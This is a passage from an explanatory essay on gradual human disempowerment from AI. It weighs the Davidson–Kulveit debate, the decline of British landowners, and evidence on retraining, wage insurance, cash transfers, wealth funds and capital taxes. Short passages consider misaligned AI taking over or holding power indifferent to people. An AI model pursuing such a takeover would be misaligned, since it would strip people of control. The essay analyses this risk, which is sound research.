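Producing the most content may not be enough to win an argument, though. One commenter recalled that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostility to it, because few writers on its own side were as witty. AI could remove this kind of advantage by making good writing cheap. If supporters of human control paid for 1% of all AI content and their opponents paid for 99%, the 1% might still be just as engaging, and people could choose the message they preferred. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

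### A few people in charge, or none?

Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that states might neglect people whose work they no longer need. His main disagreement is that he thinks a small number of owners, executives and officials would keep power, rather than everyone losing it. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the governments most involved. He finds it hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they lost control, especially if truthful AI advisers could warn them.

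He makes an exception for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users didn't intend. He guesses that, without misalignment, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He made this rough estimate after a couple of days with the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people will voluntarily hand over more and more power even if alignment is solved.

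Kulveit replies that leaders have less control over institutions than Davidson assumes. A president or chief executive who acts against the institution's interests may not last long. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they hadn't made. If the systems served the president personally, the country could become a dictatorship, and many people inside and outside the government would resist that. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of great wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

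Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In it, about 20 companies develop advanced AI, and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Many people prefer AI that flatters them to AI that gives unwelcome warnings, so companies stop offering the second kind. Leaders can't agree to slow down because no country can verify another's AI without inspecting its training data and code, which would reveal valuable secrets. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought change on that scale unlikely.

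For someone without property or a job, it may make little difference at first whether a few people or no people are in charge, but it could matter a great deal for their chances of regaining economic leverage. Members of a human elite can disagree, and some may seek public support against their rivals, as Lizzeri and Persico think happened in Britain. They can also change their minds, and their heirs may see things differently. If AI systems held the power and didn't care what people wanted, people couldn't regain leverage in any of these ways.

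### Would people have time to respond?

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would be easier to stop than an AI takeover or a coup, which could be over before most people understood it. People could watch gradual disempowerment happening, learn which parts of the argument for expecting it were right, and use AI to help them respond. They would also have more reason to act as the harm grew.

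The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He says gradual scenarios lack social mechanisms, by which he means the recurring processes through which people and institutions respond to new technology. The scenarios describe how one loss leads to another but leave out the reactions that might slow or reverse the losses. For example, people who lose their jobs may blame AI, organise, and win restrictions on it. In the two-state model, r would then grow as people become more alarmed.

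Jedlička points to earlier resistance by workers, including the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rioters attacked threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. He suggests that the skilled professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. He also expects responses to differ by country, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and China's government has tighter control over companies. AI may therefore spread in different ways and at different speeds.

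Jedlička is right that it is unrealistic to assume a passive public. But people can resist without succeeding, and he says that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived. He also expects many workers and businesses to become dependent on AI and defend it against its opponents. If the argument about competition is correct, a country that protected human jobs might fall behind its rivals and have to drop the protection. And Kulveit and colleagues do give automated security as one reason a revolt might fail.

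Having time also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. American tariffs on Chinese goods came late and didn't bring back the lost jobs. In the model, a response that starts in the fifth year has a much better chance of succeeding than one that starts in the eighth.

### Britain's landowners after grain prices fell

In his exchange with Davidson, Kulveit used the British monarchy to show that formal power can outlast real power. A commenter objected that English kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. Britain's landowners are a better test because they had dominated the country's politics for centuries and lost power mostly peacefully after a severe economic shock.

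In 1846, Britain repealed the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports. Railways and steamships then made it much cheaper to bring wheat from the Americas. Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024) report in *The Distributional Consequences of Trade* that wheat prices fell by about 15% relative to products such as meat and wool between 1846 and 1871, and by a further 26% by 1901. By then, 95% of Britain's imported wheat came from the New World.

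One study compared more than 10,000 parishes in England and Wales by how well their soil and climate suited wheat. The parishes had followed similar paths in the first half of the nineteenth century. By 1901, population in wheat-growing parishes was 18% lower relative to the others, and property values were 24% lower. More people there also needed poor relief. Many farm workers moved to towns, but landowners couldn't move their land. Some switched from grain to livestock, which limited their losses, but David Grigg estimates that average farm rents still fell by 29% between 1877 and 1901.

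#### They kept office for decades

Landowners lost political office more slowly than they lost rent. The history blogger richardjohnbr (2011), in *did political establishment change*, counts 27 landowners among the 49 men who served in the Cabinet between 1868 and 1886 (55%), and 49 among the 101 who served between 1886 and 1914 (nearly half).

Landowners also kept power locally. After 1870, new state schools were funded by property taxes, which fell mostly on landowners. *Landed Elites and Education Provision in England and Wales* (Goñi, 2016) found that counties where fewer people owned the land raised less money for education and built fewer schools. This fits the idea that elites hold down education spending when they have to fund it and don't expect to benefit.

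But holding office didn't restore landowners' economic position, because they could no longer use it to make everyone else pay more for wheat. Germany put tariffs on grain in 1879, while Britain kept importing it freely. One likely reason is that most British voters now wanted cheap bread. The reform of 1867 had given the vote to many urban workers and, according to Berlinski and Dewan, increased the voting population by 97%.

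Their formal powers disappeared much later, in stages. In 1909, the House of Lords, where hereditary peers sat by right, rejected a budget that raised taxes on the rich. After two general elections, the Parliament Act of 1911 stopped the Lords from rejecting money bills and let them delay other bills for only two years, according to Revision World's *Politics and parties 1868–1918*. The House of Lords Library records that a 1999 law removed most hereditary peers but let up to 92 remain. On 29 April 2026, the last of them lost their automatic right to sit, and the government gave 29 of them life peerages. Hereditary seats ended about 150 years after the fall in grain prices.

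#### They also stayed rich

Losing influence did not make the aristocracy poor. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) tracks the values of estates that peers left at death. It shows no fall in their average wealth during the agricultural depression, even relative to the rest of the country. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. The figures leave out land held in family settlements, which was much of what the old families owned, so they may miss some of the early losses. New peerages for rich businessmen also hid some of the decline between the wars.

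Bond and Morton think the aristocracy lost political influence largely through the growth of new parties and limits on the House of Lords. That makes it hard to attribute the loss to falling grain prices. More people had begun to get the vote before prices fell, and the aristocracy would probably have lost power to a mass electorate even if wheat had stayed expensive.

The landowners' case is evidence against the idea that political power must disappear soon after an economic role does. Landowners had decades to adapt, and those with other assets could live well without high rents. But they are a better guide to people who own capital than to workers who depend on wages, because they began with great wealth and a legal right to sit in Parliament, which most people displaced by AI would not have.

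Even with those advantages, peers never regained their old position. Their wealth had begun to recover by the 1980s and eventually returned to its Victorian level, adjusted for inflation, but not relative to the rest of the country. In the terms used for gradual disempowerment, their loss was relative rather than absolute.

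## Which policies help people and places recover, and do they restore leverage?

The best programmes for displaced workers raise their earnings by several thousand dollars a year, and a large public investment can bring industry to a poor region and keep it there for decades. Nearly all of these gains come from moving people into jobs that employers want to fill. Cash payments, public wealth funds and shares could still help if there were few such jobs, but they replace income better than they replace leverage.

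A policy restores income if people can again buy what they could before. It restores bargaining power if they have something others need and can refuse to supply it. It protects political control if people who live on payments can stop the payer from reducing the payments. A retired miner with a good state pension has an income, but she can't strike, and her control over the pension depends on her vote.

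### Retraining

Trade Adjustment Assistance gave American workers who lost their jobs to imports free training and longer unemployment benefits. It had a poor reputation. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026) describes a government-commissioned 2012 evaluation that put the program's net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. After four years, participants had almost caught up with other unemployed workers, but they hadn't made up for the income they lost while training.

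Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion by taking advantage of the way the government handled applications.

1. After a layoff, a government investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused it. If so, the workers qualified for help.
2. Some investigators approved far more cases than others, even within the same industry.
3. Cases went to investigators largely according to workload, so similar workers had different chances of approval by luck.
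4. Comparing workers whose cases went to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones therefore shows what the programme did.

Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those who took up the retraining programme gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't retrain. About a third of the gain came from higher pay and the rest from more time in work. In areas with high unemployment, participants were also about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry.

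A simple comparison gives the opposite result, with approved workers earning $964 a year less than the others. People with poor prospects may be more likely to get into the programme, which would make the programme look harmful. The 2012 evaluation may have had the same problem. It also followed people for only four years, many of them spent two or three of those years in training, and the study coincided with the Great Recession.

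By the tenth year in Hyman's study, retrained workers were earning no more per year than the others. Their earlier gains faded only in states where training was short, so Hyman suspects that the courses taught skills that soon became obsolete. Skills could become obsolete even sooner if AI changes jobs faster than trade did.

The programme also did not reach most of the people it was meant to help. Leibenluft notes that as many as 2 million Americans lost their jobs to Chinese competition in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training.

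America's general programme for jobseekers often doesn't move people into a different kind of work. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) covers 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023. Of the participants with adequate records, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. Only about 5% of participants received any training, and most of the others got lighter help such as job-search advice. Apprenticeships had the best results, though the people who got them may have had better prospects anyway.

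Training can still help people whose work is exposed to AI. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who trained through the same programme with similar people who only got help looking for work. For people from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from moving into occupations less exposed to AI, so the larger gain depends on those occupations continuing to hire.

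#### Training for particular industries

Some programmes train people for jobs in a specific industry that is hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four sets of randomised trials, covering eight American programmes and 6,465 people. The programmes screened applicants, and a lottery decided which suitable ones got a place. Those who did were taught skills for jobs in fields such as health care or information technology and helped to find work.

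In the year after training, applicants offered a place earned 14% to 38% more than those who weren't. Three of the four evaluations followed people for at least five years, one of them for eleven, and their latest results still showed gains of 12% to 34%. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than from more people being in work.

These are the strongest results for any kind of training, but they come from motivated low-income applicants who passed a screening. A 55-year-old who has spent her career as a machinist might gain less. One New York programme that trained people for environmental clean-up work had little effect on earnings. The approach also depends on correctly predicting which industry will keep hiring.

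### Wage insurance

Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The American scheme paid up to half of the loss for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. A worker who went from $40,000 a year to $32,000 could get $4,000 a year, or $8,000 in total.

Only workers aged 50 or over qualified for wage insurance, so *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just above and just below that age. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which might lead some people to stop working. To remove this effect, the paper makes the same comparison among workers whose applications for trade assistance the government had rejected.

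Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. That is about a quarter of what workers just under 50 earned over the same period.

Eligible workers earned more mainly because they found work about three months sooner. Long unemployment can lower later pay, so finding work sooner may have protected them from further losses. They didn't settle for lower wages, and they were no more likely than others to change industry or move. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits, though that might not hold if it covered many more workers.

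How well wage insurance works depends heavily on its eligibility rules. A Canadian scheme paid 75% of the difference between workers' old and new pay, but required them to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and it had only modest effects. In the American scheme, over 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. A German scheme required people to apply before starting their new job, and few did.

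Earlier evidence from Virginia in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) suggests that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. Wage insurance is much simpler to run because nobody has to guess which skills employers will want, but it pays nothing to people who can't find work.

### Denmark's benefits and duties

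Danish unemployment insurance pays up to 90% of previous earnings, capped at about $3,000 a month, for up to two years. In return, recipients must look for work, meet a caseworker regularly and attend any training the caseworker assigns. Denmark spends as much as 2% of GDP on help of this kind.

Many Danish job centres assign people to caseworkers by the day of the month they were born, and some caseworkers send far more people to training than others. *What Works for the Unemployed?* (Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, 2025) uses these differences much as Hyman used those between investigators. It estimates that classroom training raised employment by 29% two years after job loss, for people whose assignment to training depended on which caseworker they had. Simple comparisons again made training look harmful, because people with worse prospects were more likely to get it.

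The gains from training went mainly to people in occupations that firms were moving abroad. According to Chicago Booth's *How Should We Help Workers Exposed to Offshoring?*, training added almost no working hours for people in low-risk occupations such as nursing. That makes sense if training works by helping people leave a shrinking occupation.

Help with job search can make it harder for people who don't receive it to find work. In the winter of 2005–06, two Danish counties gave early courses and frequent meetings to newly unemployed people born in the first half of the month. Participants found work about 30% faster than people born in the second half. But *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) found that the second group found work more slowly than unemployed people in other counties. Some participants had apparently got jobs that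 the second group would otherwise have filled.

Suppose 100 people compete for 60 jobs, and 50 of them get help with their applications. Total employment stays at 60 even if the helped group gets 36 of the jobs and the other group gets 24, but comparing the groups would make the help appear to raise employment from 48% to 72%. Gautier and colleagues used a model fitted to the Danish results to estimate that giving the programme to everyone would raise unemployment by about half a percentage point. Employers seemed to create some extra vacancies in response, but not enough to make up for the extra competition.

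### Investing in a region

The Tennessee Valley Authority is one of the largest attempts to develop an American region. From 1933, the federal government built dams, roads and a canal in what was then one of the poorest parts of the country. The federal subsidy peaked in the early 1950s at about 10% of a typical household's income and largely stopped after 1959.

Congress considered creating authorities like the Tennessee Valley Authority in other regions but never did, so Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, could use those regions as a comparison group. They got similar results when they compared the valley with the rest of the South and with the rest of the country.

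| Extra job growth per decade | 1940–1960, with large subsidies | 1960–2000, with few |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | About 10 to 12 points | About 3 points |
| Farming | About 11 to 12 points | −13 to −16 points |

The farming jobs disappeared once the subsidies ended, but manufacturing kept growing faster than elsewhere for another forty years. By 2000, the valley had roughly 40% more factory jobs than it would otherwise have had. Early growth seems to have attracted more factories through agglomeration economies, which Brazil's shrinking regions may have lost.

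Kline and Moretti estimate that the Tennessee Valley Authority's long-run benefits to the country were worth $23.8 billion and its costs $17.3 billion. All of the net benefit came from the infrastructure, because the gains from factories clustering in the valley were offset by losses in the places they might otherwise have gone. They found no sign of a threshold beyond which local industry would sustain its new size on its own. In their model, the extra jobs eventually disappear as the dams and roads wear out. This is some evidence against sharp tipping points in regional employment, but it reveals little about political influence.

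The valley was a poor farming region that had never had much industry, so it may not be a good guide to a former steel town. American aid to places hurt by trade has been much smaller than the aid the valley received. Leibenluft reports that a programme for communities affected by the North American Free Trade Agreement got less than $45 million and took over three years to start providing money. A dam's electricity also brings jobs only if the businesses that use it need workers, and a highly automated data centre could use the same electricity and employ very few people.

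### Cash payments

Cash is the simplest way to help people nobody will hire. In a trial by the American non-profit OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payments reduced recipients' working time by a little over an hour a week on average.

The trial also tested whether cash gives workers more bargaining power. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although in theory someone with $1,000 a month can turn down a bad job and wait for a better one. Permanent payments might have a larger effect, especially if everyone in a town received them and local employers had to compete for staff. But being able to refuse a job gives people leverage only if the employer needs someone to do it.

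### Public wealth funds

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund built up from oil and mineral revenue. Through 2025, the payment ranged from $331 to $3,284 per person. A family of four could receive several thousand dollars in a good year, but the dividend was never enough to live on.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied Alaska's yearly cash payments to residents by comparing the state with a synthetic control made from other states. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked less, but recipients also spent more in local shops and restaurants, which then needed more staff. In a highly automated economy, extra spending would create fewer jobs.

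Alaska's experience also suggests that voters can preserve a popular payment, though not its size. The state constitution protects the money saved in the fund but not the dividend. In 2016, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022 per person. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year and confirmed that politicians could set the amount each year. In 2018, voters elected a governor who had promised to restore the full payment, but the legislature has not gone back to the old formula. Alaskans still have a dividend after more than forty years.

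Norway's fund is much larger, at around $2 trillion. In a typical year the government can spend 3% of it, or nearly $11,000 per person. The money goes into the state budget, so Norwegians receive public services and lower taxes instead of a dividend. This means researchers have no separate payment whose effect on employment they could measure.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. That gives Norwegians a good income from foreign companies but little control over them. To influence how AI companies behave, a public fund would need much larger stakes or shares with special voting rights. Even then, whoever controlled the fund would have that influence.

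### Giving people shares of their own

Governments could instead give people shares directly. Politicians can't cut a shareholder's dividend in the annual budget, so people would depend less on the state, though they would still need it to enforce their property rights.

The amounts so far are small. Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. If the investment earns 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth about $2,400 when the child turns 18. An annual withdrawal of 4% would then be less than $100.

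People can also sell what they own. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply because they needed the money, and ownership soon became concentrated. A trust that paid people the income without letting them sell the shares would avoid this, but its managers would control the votes.

### Taxing capital and AI

Large payments would eventually need a tax base other than wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood divide the problem into two stages. In the first, AI replaces human workers but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Governments could then rely mainly on consumption taxes, which capital owners would pay when they spent their profits.

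In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of output themselves, for example to build more computers, so a tax on what people consume would miss much of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a resource that grows. Suppose the systems are worth $100 billion and grow by 10% a year before tax. If people take 10% every year, they get $10 billion a year and growth stops. If they take 2%, they get $2 billion in the first year, but the systems keep growing by 8% a year, and the yearly tax passes $10 billion after 21 years. The best tax rate depends on how patient people are. Waiting makes sense only if people expect to have enough power to collect the tax later.

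The tax rate needed depends on what the tax is for. Suppose an economy produces $100,000 per adult, and the typical adult earns $60,000 in wages and owns no capital. Suppose labour's share then falls from 60% to 20%, and the government taxes capital income to replace the lost wages.

| Output per adult | Wages | Income from capital | Tax on capital income that restores $60,000 | Tax that restores a 60% share |
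|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | 12.5% | 50% |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $240,000 | 0% | 50% |

Growth makes it much easier to restore people's old standard of living, but it doesn't reduce the tax needed to restore their share of the economy. The example ignores existing taxes and assumes owners don't respond by investing less or moving abroad. They might do both, so a high tax on capital would probably need agreement between several countries.

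### Income, bargaining power and control

| Policy | Restores income | Restores bargaining power | Protects control over the payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Often, though gains may fade | Yes, while employers need the new skill | Leaves no lasting payment to protect |
| Wage insurance | Mainly in the first few years | Slightly, by getting people back to work sooner | Weakly; the US scheme closed to new applicants |
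| Benefits with training and job-search help | Yes, for a limited time | Partly, since people can wait for a better job but must follow the rules | Depends on voters and taxpayers |
| Regional investment | Yes, for decades in the Tennessee Valley | Yes, while local firms need workers | Leaves no personal payment to protect |
| Cash payments | Yes, if large enough | Only while employers need people | Weakly, without legal protection |
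| Public wealth fund | Partly, at its present size in Alaska | Only if the public controls large voting stakes | Better for the fund than for the payments |
| Individual shares | Very little, at present amounts | Only if small shareholders vote together | Better than cash, unless people sell |
| Taxes on capital or AI | Yes, if governments can collect them | No, not directly | Depends on who controls the state |

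The policies that most increase people's bargaining power are those that get them into work, so these policies would fail if employers no longer needed people. The others could still work if demand for labour collapsed, but most would leave people dependent on a government or a fund. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this dependence would weaken citizens unless they had some other leverage over the state.

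Help can also reduce the pressure for something better. Leibenluft cites research finding that American counties where more applications for trade assistance had succeeded were less likely to ask for tariffs. Another study linked higher approval rates for applications to slightly lower support for Donald Trump in 2016. This gives governments that want to keep trade open a reason to compensate workers. But people who accept payments in place of their jobs may stop demanding guarantees that the payments will continue. American unions made a similar complaint in the 1970s, calling trade assistance "burial insurance".

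### What has to come first

Retraining and wage insurance are most useful while AI is displacing some workers and other employers are still hiring. Governments can introduce them after layoffs begin, but delay hurts displaced workers. Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962 but approved no applications until November 1969, largely because workers had to prove that trade agreements were the main cause of their job loss. Proving that AI had caused a layoff would be at least as hard. Leibenluft therefore recommends better support for all displaced workers, whatever the cause, with extra help for those who face particular difficulties.

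A government could wait even longer to start cash payments, since many governments started them within weeks during the 2020 pandemic. It would need enough revenue, and citizens would need enough influence to make it act. A wealth fund takes much longer to build. If a country saved 1% of GDP every year and earned 4% on it, the fund would be worth about 30% of GDP after twenty years, ignoring economic growth. Spending 3% of the fund each year would then provide 0.9% of GDP, or $900 per adult in an economy that produces $100,000 per adult. A government that took shares in AI companies while the shares were still cheap could build a larger fund sooner, though it would lose money if it chose the wrong companies.

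Legal protections for the payments need to come first, while people still have the leverage to win them. Alaskans voted to put their fund in the state constitution in 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the pipeline that made the state rich. No generation had yet grown up relying on the money, and politicians weren't used to spending it. But the voters left the dividend out of the constitution, so forty years later the governor could halve it with a veto.
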